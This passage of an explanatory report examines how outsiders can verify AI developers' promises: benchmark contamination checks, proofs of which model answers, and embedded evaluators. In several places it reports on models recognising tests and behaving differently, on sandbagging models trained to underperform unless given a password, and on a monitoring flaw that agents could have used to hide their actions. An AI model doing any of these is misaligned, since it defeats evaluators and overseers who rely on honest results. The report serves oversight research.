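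A cap that limits research to a share of a company's compute rises as the company's total compute grows. Twenty per cent of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 would be $1.79 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $1.20 billion on all training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025. A company could also raise its allowance by keeping extra chips idle, unless the parties exclude idle chips from the total. In the ledger, excluding them would raise the research share from 20% to 22%.

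A cap might also slow progress less than its size suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one, so American companies could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than expected. The article offers this to reassure people who fear that China would overtake the United States, but it is also a reason to doubt that a cap would delay progress by much. Cutting research from 66% to 20% of a company's compute divides research compute by 3.3. Tom's Hardware's estimates suggest that Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold in a year, and at that rate the cut would undo about nine months of growth. If the company's total compute then kept growing just as fast, so would its research compute.

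Researchers at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would apply restrictions only after AI-run research had passed an agreed threshold of danger. Companies would then have incentives to move compute to safety work or to wider use of existing models. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks, especially if governments regulate badly. They still want to develop verification technology now, because their preferred approach would be impossible without preparation.

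Lifland and colleagues call compute shares an imperfect proxy for risk and would check them against measured capabilities. If models improved faster than expected under the minimum shares, the government would raise the minimums. Faster improvement could mean that a company had cheated or that an honest company had found a better algorithm. To tell which, auditors would have to search the workload logs for the experiments that led to the improvement.

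## Promises not to train on shared test questions

A workload log can show how many chip-hours a training run used without showing what text went into it, so it may not reveal a broken promise about training data. Suppose a developer agrees to keep 300 test questions out of training and then trains on them anyway. At 2,000 tokens for each question and its solution, the set would total 600,000 tokens, or about one part in 17 million of a 10-trillion-token training set. If all of them were in one of the run's 1,000 segments, inspectors who re-ran 30 segments would have a 3% chance of picking the one that contained them. Verifiers have therefore mostly looked for signs of such training in the finished model.

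### What OpenAI could see of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the mathematicians who wrote the problems signed non-disclosure agreements and were told not to discuss them by email or put them in online editors. Many did not know that OpenAI was paying for the work. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and can read the statements and solutions of all but a holdout set.

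OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath and its access to the problems became public in stages. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it said had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, and Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. In January 2025 the LessWrong post complained that Epoch had not told contributors about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that this had been a mistake, and confirmed that OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions. By 19 January the press had reported the story in *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). Besiroglu said the contract had stopped Epoch from naming its funder, but Epoch later acknowledged that it could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, without naming it.

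Epoch and OpenAI had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. Readers of the post urged Epoch to get this in writing. One contributor doubted that it would help, because nobody could check whether OpenAI had complied, and developers often train on data without noticing. Another reader thought a written promise would at least expose OpenAI to more legal risk if a whistleblower came forward.

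The agreement, as Besiroglu described it, also did not rule out testing many versions of a model on the questions and keeping the best. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on 250 questions, and each version can solve 25% of such problems. Luck alone will give their scores a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, and the best of the 20 will typically score around 30%, a gain of five points without any training on the questions. OpenAI staff said that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all, which would exclude this kind of selection too.

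Nobody has publicly shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but OpenAI has not published the records an outsider would need to confirm that it complied.

### What the holdout set could show

Besiroglu presented the holdout set as an existing safeguard, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's 25% score was genuine, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test.

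The finished set was to contain 50 problems. A model that had learned the answers to the other 250 should do noticeably worse on these, but 50 problems is a small sample. A model that really solves 25% would get 12 or 13 right on average, and seven or fewer only about 4.5% of the time, so Epoch could reasonably treat seven or fewer as suspicious. But if training on the answers had raised the model's score from a true 15% to 25%, it would still get more than seven of the new problems right nearly half the time, and Epoch would miss the breach.

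OpenAI would also receive the statements of the 50 problems and keep ownership of them. It could hire mathematicians to solve them, or have a stronger model try, and then train on the results. The holdout set therefore tests whether a model benefited from the solutions Epoch supplied, but it offers much less protection against a developer that works out its own.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, and it scored about 10%. That this was lower than OpenAI's own result from the previous December wasn't evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because the two tests differed in other ways. The released model was different from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI may have allowed its model more compute per problem, and Epoch used a newer version of the problem set. To detect contamination, a tester has to compare the same model, under the same conditions, on questions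 the developer had and questions it didn't.

### A familiar order

An outsider without a holdout set can look for signs of memorisation. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this for tests published as a file. If the questions are in an arbitrary order, a model that has never seen the file should not assign that order a higher probability than any other, but a model that trained on the file may do so because it has learned which question follows which.

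The tester measures how likely the model finds the questions in their published order, using the same token probabilities as a perplexity score, and then does the same for m random shuffles. If k of the shuffles turn out at least as likely as the published order, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (1 + m)

The p-value, p, is the chance that an uncontaminated model would favour the published order at least this strongly. If the model assigns a higher likelihood to one of 99 shuffles than to the published order, p is 2/100, or 2%. For a very short test, the tester can try every order. Five questions have 120 possible orders, so if the published one is the most likely, p is 1/120, or 0.8%. Three questions have only six orders, so p can't be lower than 1/6, or about 17%, even if the model has memorised the whole file.

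For longer tests, Oren and colleagues split the file into sections, measured how much more probability the model gave the published order of each section than the average shuffled order, and combined the results with a standard statistical test. They trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on text containing planted test files, and could detect files of 1,000 questions that appeared only a few times in that text. When they applied the method to several publicly available models, they found little evidence of widespread contamination.

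The method raises a false alarm if the published order was not arbitrary. If a test runs from easy questions to hard ones, a model may assign that order a higher probability even if it has never encountered the test. A cheat can also defeat the method by shuffling the questions before training. And the tester needs the model's token probabilities, which many companies don't reveal for their best models.

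### Marker strings

Test makers can plant a marker, often called a canary, in every file to help detect contamination later. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, uses a long random identifier next to a sentence asking developers to keep the file out of training data. The identifier has more than 10³⁶ possible values, too many to guess, so if a model completes it from the first few characters, the string was in the training data.

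That still doesn't prove the questions were in the training data. The BIG-bench string also appears on web pages that discuss contamination, and a model could have learned it from those. Somebody may also copy the questions to another website without the string, where a developer's software will collect them with everything else.

Markers work best with a cooperative developer, who can search for them and discard the files that contain them. A developer's own checks can bring a leak to light, as when OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench had got into GPT-4's training data by mistake. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 disclosed this and left the benchmark out of the published results. A developer that wants to cheat can run the same search, delete the marker and keep the questions. The model will then never recite the marker, so its failure to do so is almost no evidence that a determined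 cheat didn't train on the test.

### Freshly written equivalents

A third approach measures how much a model's score benefits from training on the test questions, regardless of whether the model remembers their text. GSM8k is a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021, and by 2024 its questions and answers had spread across the internet. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write more than 1,200 new problems of the same kind, without help from language models. They called the new set GSM1k and matched it to GSM8k on measures such as the number of steps in a solution and how often people get it right.

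Some models did clearly worse on the new problems. The first version of the paper reported drops of up to 13 percentage points, and a revised version reported drops of up to 8. For a model that gets 80% right on sets of over 1,200 questions each, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 3 points, so it is unlikely to explain a drop of 8. The leading commercial models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the wording of the old problems also tended to have larger gaps, as expected if they had memorised some of them, but the relationship was far from perfect. Zhang and colleagues noted that even the models with gaps could solve many problems they had never seen.

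A gap doesn't have to come from training on the test. A developer may have bought thousands of practice problems written in the style of GSM8k, or chosen among versions of its model by their GSM8k scores. Neither would break a promise that covers only the test questions. The comparison also reveals little when a model scores as high as 98% on both sets, because there is little room for a gap whether or not the developer trained on the test.

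Writing new test questions is expensive, and they stop being secret once they are used, because a company that runs its own model receives every question testers send it. Contributors to the LessWrong discussion disagreed about how likely a company would be to extract test questions from its logs. A tester can reduce the risk by using a service that keeps no logs, but then has to trust the company's claim that it keeps none.

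### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks taken from real open-source projects. In each task, a model reads a bug report and has to change the program so that it passes hidden tests. The original programmers fixed these bugs years ago, and their fixes are on public websites.

OpenAI found that leading models, including its own and its rivals', could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some of the tasks. It also examined 138 tasks that models often failed, and judged that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. Such tests can unintentionally help detect contamination. One test required a setting named `edit_only`, which the task description never mentioned. A competent programmer would have had little chance of choosing that name, but OpenAI's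 model did, and in its reasoning it recalled the project's release notes, which describe the setting.

This is stronger evidence of exposure than a high score, since the model's output included information it could hardly have derived, but it is poor evidence of cheating. Coding models ought to be trained on documents like release notes, and a developer that collects public code will pick up the fixes too. If several competitors' models show the same signs, that also suggests a common source on the web. To argue that a developer did this on purpose, an accuser would need evidence that collecting web data wouldn't account for, such as a separate file of test answers that the developer repeated many times late in training, or a message asking somebody to add it.

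Parties can decide in advance how much intent should matter. An accidental leak breaks a promise not to train on the questions, but if the promise is not to "knowingly" train on them, a verifier has to establish what people at the company knew. A reasonable compromise would require developers to filter the questions out of their training data, report any leak they find, and withdraw the affected scores, as OpenAI did with BIG-bench.

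### How well the tests work on newer models

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that methods based on memorization still work well. The researchers trained small models with test questions mixed into the data. When there was a lot of other training text for the model's size, as there is for many modern models, a model could see a question 144 times and later lose the benefit. Accidental leaks early in training are therefore somewhat less worrying, but a developer who wants the benefit will add the questions near the end.

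Detection methods can miss that a reasoning model was trained on test questions. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) first trained models directly on test questions, which the usual methods could detect. After brief reinforcement learning, the signs had largely faded. They also took a model that already reasoned well and, as the final training step, trained it on test questions with worked reasoning. Most detection methods then did little better than guessing.

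Tests designed around a particular benchmark can still find signs that a model trained on it. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the description of a software fault and asked which file contained it. The best model named the correct file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench tasks, but no more than 53% of the time on tasks from projects outside the benchmark. Some of that difference may arise because SWE-bench uses famous projects, which the model could know well without having trained on the benchmark's questions.

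Paraphrasing the test questions makes detection even harder. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 13 billion weights on reworded test questions. The model scored about as well as GPT-4 on those tests, but a search for matching strings of words would not have flagged its training data. The table compares how the methods handle these problems.

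| Method | Accidental leak | Paraphrased questions | Developer who removes markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order test | Looks the same as cheating | Usually missed, especially if shuffled | Still works if the order survives |
| Marker strings | Looks the same as cheating, and may come from a page without the questions | Missed unless the marker stayed with the text | Defeated |
| Fresh equivalents | Shows the same gap as cheating | Can still show a gap | Still works |
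| Asking for details the model couldn't work out | Looks the same as cheating | May reveal a remembered answer | Still works, unless the developer trains the model not to recite |

Testing with new questions is the most robust method because it doesn't depend on how the old ones entered the training data. None of the methods can distinguish an accident from a deliberate breach using the model alone.

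### What training records would add

With access to the training data, a verifier could search for the questions directly. For FrontierMath, the search would require both Epoch's remaining solutions and OpenAI's training data, which neither would want to reveal to the other. A neutral cluster like the one Shavit proposed for re-running training could hold both and report only whether the search found a match. The search would take much less compute than training. If the developer had given hash commitments to its data before the run, it couldn't later delete the file containing the questions without being detected.

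The records would also help establish whether a breach was deliberate. They could show whether a question arrived in a general web crawl or in a file an employee added, how many times the model trained on it, and whether anyone had switched off the filter that should have removed it. Logs of test runs would show how often the developer had scored unfinished models on the benchmark, which would expose the selection of lucky versions described earlier.

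Finding no test questions in the training data is weaker evidence of compliance than finding them is of a breach. The developer may not have handed over all the data, and a simple search misses paraphrases. In reinforcement learning, the test answers may never appear in the training text, because the developer can use them solely to decide which of the model's attempts to reward. Inspectors would then have to examine the grading software and the problems it drew on.

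### The mathematicians' Codex sessions

A dispute in September 2026 concerned data that was never meant to be a test. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an unreleased model had settled a famous question about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that the effort cost millions of dollars and used roughly 10,000 AI agents. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, had just published closely related results. They had worked on the project for about a year and had put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, throughout.

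Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. In a statement quoted by Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, he said OpenAI told him the model didn't look up user data. When he asked again about training, he said, OpenAI gave no answer. He added that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used the data and that he wasn't accusing anyone.

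OpenAI answered in its announcement that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it added that "we cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. De-identified data has had names and other personal details removed, but The Indian Express' *Navier-Stokes problem* points out that the ideas can remain.

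The next day OpenAI went further, telling the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training. La Nación's *¿La IA puede robarse tus ideas?* (2026) describes this as ruling out the possibility that OpenAI had earlier left open, but the statement covers only one of the two mathematicians, one product and two months of a project that lasted about a year. Those months include the most important period, because the pair made their breakthrough on 15 August. However, the statement doesn't cover Alpöge's sessions or the earlier drafts, so both of OpenAI's answers could be true.

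The dates don't settle the question either. OpenAI says it began training the new model on 28 August and set its agents to work on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the great open problems. The drafts with the breakthrough therefore existed before training began, so the model could have learned from them, but the timing doesn't make this likely.

Buckmaster was suspicious because OpenAI's proof involves a fluid pushed by an outside force, an approach he said almost nobody else was pursuing. OpenAI has a plausible reply, since it gave all four versions of the official problem to different groups of agents, and two of those versions allow such a force. On a simpler related problem, its agents proved a result without an outside force, while the mathematicians had proved one with it. According to Quanta Magazine, both teams also relied heavily on a public strategy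 developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so similar proofs wouldn't show that one team had copied the other.

The rumour could have helped OpenAI even if no data leaked. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, asks whether merely knowing that an unpublished solution exists might lead a company to spend millions of dollars trying to solve the problem first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the rumour prompted the company's attempt.

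As evidence, Buckmaster could show what he had typed into Codex and when, and point to any unusual step that appears in both proofs, but he couldn't see what OpenAI had trained on. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* lists what would help settle the dispute: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could use that data for training, and the agents' logs. If the pair had switched off the setting that lets OpenAI train on users' data, training on their sessions would have broken a promise. Otherwise, OpenAI's terms may have allowed it, and the complaint would be about consent and credit.

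The agents' logs could show whether an agent had opened the drafts while working on the proof, but not what the model had learned beforehand. To establish that, OpenAI would have to show how it selects user data, what it removes, and which data went into this model. Andreas Thom, a mathematician who suspects that his ChatGPT conversations informed an earlier OpenAI result, has asked the company for similar evidence. InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026) reports his view that only OpenAI has the information needed to settle the question. An OpenAI researcher had told him "that did not happen", but Thom thought the answer covered only direct access to his chats.

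A test of the model itself might still be possible. The pair could pick unpublished passages from abandoned drafts and mix each one with 99 decoys on the same mathematics. If the model assigned the genuine passage the highest probability of the hundred, the p-value would be 1%, as in the order test. The decoys would have to come from the same AI tools as the drafts, because an OpenAI model may assign high probability to any text written by another OpenAI model. The test would also need the weights from 5 September, when the agents finished the proof, since any later model could have been trained on the published papers. OpenAI would have to keep that checkpoint, commit to its hash, and let a neutral party run the test.

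## Promises that outsiders will test the model that is deployed

An outside test is useful to customers and rivals only if the company deploys the model that outsiders tested. In April 2025 Meta gave the ranking site LMArena a different version of Llama 4 from the one it released, and users worked this out within days.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

A visitor to LMArena types a question, gets replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417, which put the model in second place. Meta said in its announcement that the rating belonged to an experimental chat version, and small print under a chart described that version as optimised for conversation.

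Users noticed that the released model didn't write the long, chatty, emoji-filled replies that the version on LMArena wrote. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the contests, so anyone could read the replies that voters had preferred. It also added the released model to the ranking, where the model came 32nd.

LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy did not match what it expected from developers, and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena did not say that Meta had broken a written rule, and it changed its policies to prevent a repeat. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants, and it separately denied training on test questions. Since Meta had disclosed the experimental version, though not prominently, the case for a breach depended on an expectation that LMArena had not stated explicitly.

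*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) later identified 27 variants that Meta had tested privately on LMArena before the release. The site allowed developers to do this and publish only the scores they liked. If all 27 variants were equally good and chance moved each rating by about 10 points, the highest rating would typically be about 20 points above the true one. Picking the top score would gain more if the variants differed in quality. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta on the ranking. LMArena disputed parts of their analysis and defended private testing as open to every developer.

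Meta publishes Llama's weights, so anyone with enough hardware could run the released model and compare it with the one on LMArena. Most leading models are available only through the developer's service, so their users need another way to tell which version they are using.

### Comparing replies

One way is to collect many replies and compare them statistically. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent the same prompts repeatedly to a commercial service and to a trusted copy of the model. They then scored every pair of replies by how often the same characters appeared in the same positions. Write A for the average similarity between two replies from the service, B for the average between two from the trusted copy, and C for the average between one of each. The difference between the two sources is

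D = A + B − 2C

If the same model wrote all the replies, the three averages should be about equal and D close to zero. If A is 0.45, B is 0.40 and C is 0.35, D is 0.15. To test whether chance could produce such a value, the tester repeatedly shuffles the replies between the two groups and recalculates D.

The method detected a typical alteration, such as compressed weights or extra training, 77% of the time with about ten samples per prompt. In 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints, each one provider's service for one Llama model, and found that 11 gave replies that did not match those from the weights Meta had published. A mismatch didn't show that a provider was cheating, because a software fault or an openly advertised compressed version would produce the same result.

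An evaluator without the weights could compare the replies it collected during its own test with replies from the public service a month later. It would need to use the same settings and hidden instructions both times, or a legitimate change to either could look like a different model.

This works badly against a provider that substitutes a cheaper model only some of the time. If it does so for a tenth of requests, D falls to a hundredth of its value for full substitution, because D is proportional to the square of the share of requests substituted. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that methods relying on text alone often failed against random substitution and against compressed models. A provider might also recognise the test prompts and answer those with the genuine model.

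Later methods deal with some of these problems. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ask the service each question once and a trusted copy the same question many times. They then score all the replies and note where the service's reply ranks among them. If the models are the same, the service's ranks over many questions spread evenly from lowest to highest. The questions can be ordinary, so a provider has trouble spotting the test. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues instead watch for changes in the probabilities that a service reports for a single token. They could detect a change as small as one step of extra training, but only where the provider reveals those probabilities.

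Fingerprints such as TOPLOC are more precise, but the verifier needs the weights, the full prompt and the random numbers used to choose the words (Song 2026, *FlashProve-Next*), and a customer of a closed model has none of these.

### A proof for each reply

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype that lets a customer check a reply without having the model's weights. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. This commitment resembles the hash commitments described earlier, except that the provider can also use it to prove facts about the weights without revealing them. For each reply, the provider generates a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produces that text when given the customer's question. The customer checks the proof using the commitment, the question and the reply, and the check fails if a different model produced the reply.

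Anthropic's researchers built FlashProve with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick. That model has about 400 billion weights but uses only some 17 billion for each token, a design known as a mixture of experts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main measurements. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, after which the provider has to commit again. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and a customer can check it in about 17 seconds without an AI chip.

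At that speed a request takes a little over nine seconds to prove. Anthropic says an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens a second on a different model but has not released its code.

Proving still takes a lot of computation. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, puts it at roughly 70 to 95 times the chip time that vLLM, a widely used serving program, needs to process the same prompts. Reading a prompt takes less chip time per token than writing a reply, so the ratio would probably be lower for a service that does both. Even so, a service handling a million 1,024-token requests a day would need about 108 H100s running around the clock to prove them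 all.

Random checks would take much less compute than checking every reply. The provider could commit to a hash of each reply, and a verifier could then choose 300 at random and demand proofs. One H100 could produce the 300 proofs in about 47 minutes. If the provider had used another model for 1% of requests, the verifier would have a 95% chance of catching it.

The verifier also has to know which model's weights the commitment refers to. A dishonest provider could publish a commitment to the cheap model under the expensive model's name and still produce a valid proof for every reply. Ticong notes that customers need to get the commitment's identifier from someone they trust. An outside evaluator could demand proofs for a sample of the replies it receives during its test, then publish the identifier with the results. Customers could then check later replies against the same identifier.

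Some of the remaining weaknesses are in the software. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that a slow version of the verifier accepts only valid statements. The fast version that customers would use has not been proved to do the same, though it agreed with the slow one on every test. Anthropic also warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the working code may not match exactly. The design hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights.

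### When the service uses different arithmetic

FlashProve can't yet be attached to an ordinary AI service, because its proofs cover a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. Commercial services use floating-point numbers and round constantly. The two versions usually rank the same next token first, but when two tokens are almost tied, a small difference in rounding can change which one ranks first.

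This becomes a serious problem over a long reply. If the two versions agree on 99% of tokens, and disagreements occur independently, the chance that they agree on all 500 tokens of a reply is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. Ticong reports that when Anthropic's researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the whole-number model, none matched the model's top choice at every position. An honest provider using ordinary floating-point inference would therefore fail nearly every exact check. FlashProve also assumes that the model always picks the most likely token, whereas services usually pick tokens partly at random.

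FlashProve has a looser setting that accepts some tokens other than the top choice. Loosening the limits makes it easier for another model's reply to pass, because a cheaper model will often choose a token that is also likely under the better one. Passing under this setting therefore doesn't establish how the text was produced. A provider could instead serve the whole-number version to everyone, but outsiders would then have to test that version as well.

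Song, an independent researcher, proposes to prove the floating-point computation itself. The provider's machines serve customers as usual and record their intermediate results. A separate program later picks random pieces of the computation and proves that each is correct to within the rounding error a chip could produce if the provider ran the computation honestly. Each piece starts from its own recorded inputs, so rounding differences don't build up across the model. Re-running short segments of training limits the build-up for inspectors in a similar way.

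The number of pieces to check depends on how many times a cheating provider can retry. The provider derives the random choice from its own committed records, so it could alter them slightly and repeat the draw until the selection missed the bad pieces. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and wants the total chance of success to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰, so each attempt can succeed with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁴. If half the pieces are bad, k checks miss them all with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so about 104 checks are needed. Song uses 105 in each of three groups, or 315 in total.

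Even with those 315 checks, a provider using the default setting can skip just under half of the computation for every reply and always pass. Song argues that the usual ways of saving money would exceed this allowance, since sending a whole request to a smaller model makes all of the computation wrong. Lowering the allowance to a tenth of the computation would require 2,073 checks and 6.6 times the work.

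Song found no false alarms among nearly two million tested blocks of the main calculations. But a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of chip time, and the mathematical argument that this version keeps the model's secrets is unfinished. The work also comes from one person and is only weeks old.

Song raises another objection to proofs that sometimes fail for honest providers. Whether a proof is possible depends on the model's hidden internal values, so a customer who sends enough requests and records which proofs fail can learn something about those values. A verifier would also have to decide whether each missing proof was due to a breach or to rounding.

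### The right model and a poor test

Even a perfect proof of identity only links a reply to a particular set of weights, and the evaluators may have tested different ones. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as final release candidates. Early access gives testers more time, but a result from an early checkpoint may no longer hold after further training. A report that gave the identifier of every checkpoint would let readers see which results applied to the released model. Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* considered this kind of version check feasible and commercially useful, partly because it would also protect developers from insider tampering.

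A model can behave differently in a product than it did in testing, even if its weights are identical. The developer may add hidden instructions, connect the model to new tools or switch off a filter that was running during the test. Song's scheme would commit the provider to the model's hidden instructions as well as its weights, but the proof only partly covers the tools and other models used with it.

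The test itself may be too small or too easy. If testers make 300 attempts to get a model to help with an attack and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be 1%. At that rate, if users of a service made a million such attempts, 10,000 would succeed. The testers may also have missed something the model can do because they gave it too little time or poor tools. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state exactly what claim a test was meant to check and give evidence that the result is valid. A zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the model wrote the 300 replies, but not that the testers had chosen good questions.

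A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models a mix of test transcripts and real ones. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that recognises a test could behave better during it, but won't necessarily do so.

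Developers can deliberately train a model to behave this way. In *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), researchers trained models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects unless the prompt contained a password. The weights were the same with and without the password, so an identity proof would pass in both cases. To look for this, evaluators would need access to the company so they could examine how it trained the model and how the model behaves in ordinary use.

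### Publication deadlines after the Seoul summit

Companies' early promises about outside scrutiny were mostly promises to publish documents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, later joined by four more, each agreed to publish a safety framework stating which severe risks they would measure and at what level of risk they would stop. The deadline was the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

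Anyone could check this promise online. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, kept a public tracker of the signatories. METR, the evaluation organisation, kept its own list and by March 2025 had counted twelve companies with a published policy. Several others had missed the deadline.

xAI published a draft framework at the Paris summit. It applied only to future models, and in it xAI promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project pointed out in May 2025 that the deadline had passed, and journalists reported the delay. xAI published the revised framework in August 2025. Outsiders could detect the delay without access to xAI's computers because the company had named a document and a date.

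Google's case was harder to judge. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a safety summary until mid-April. In the meantime, Google said it considered the release experimental. The Seoul commitments call for transparency but set no deadline for reporting after a model's release, so critics could prove the delay more easily than a breach. In August, sixty British legislators signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its word. Google told Time that it had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute, but only after the release.

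The promise to involve outside testers was weaker still. The Seoul text asks companies to consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". A company that commissioned no outside tests could say it had judged them inappropriate, and an outsider could not refute this.

Some evidence of outside testing comes from the testers. A list in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* records whether the developer took part in each assessment. For example, METR lists its report on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a partnership, and published it on 27 February 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. It lists its report on DeepSeek-R1 as having no company involvement. Readers can see from the list that an assessment took place, but they need the report to find out which version METR tested and what information it had access to.

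### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are supposed to see much more. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting independent assessors with the same kind of access as an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Two outside groups had already tried a small version of this at OpenAI that summer.

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and the safety group Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. They worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their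 actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness affecting its safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive details from the summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose on their own what it had removed, so readers couldn't tell whether the missing parts would have changed the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave readers more assurance. METR stated that, except where noted, it had left out nothing important to its conclusions at the companies' request.

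On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "deep access" to the models and systems in its own laboratories, including checkpoints, source code and training data. The four agreements differ considerably in their details.

Apollo was to have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined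 to confirm something.

METR had proposed a broad survey but was assigned only to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce had six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests and could not publish results about models used only inside the company. Goodfire was to study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

These are useful projects, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (cited earlier as thezvi) thinks they fall well short of Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, he points out that the assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging and can talk to only some employees. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the arrangement a retreat. All three know OpenAI from the inside but are in dispute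 with it. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that he thought the company had already promised.

An outsider can check several parts of the November arrangement. If the assessments began at the announcement, Transluce's six weeks would end around New Year and Apollo's four months would end in mid-March 2027. The assessors can say publicly whether they got access, and outsiders would eventually notice if a report never appeared. Some of the later work is less certain, because OpenAI and Transluce only "share the intent" to do a second assessment in early 2027, and OpenAI's agreement with METR on another study is preliminary.

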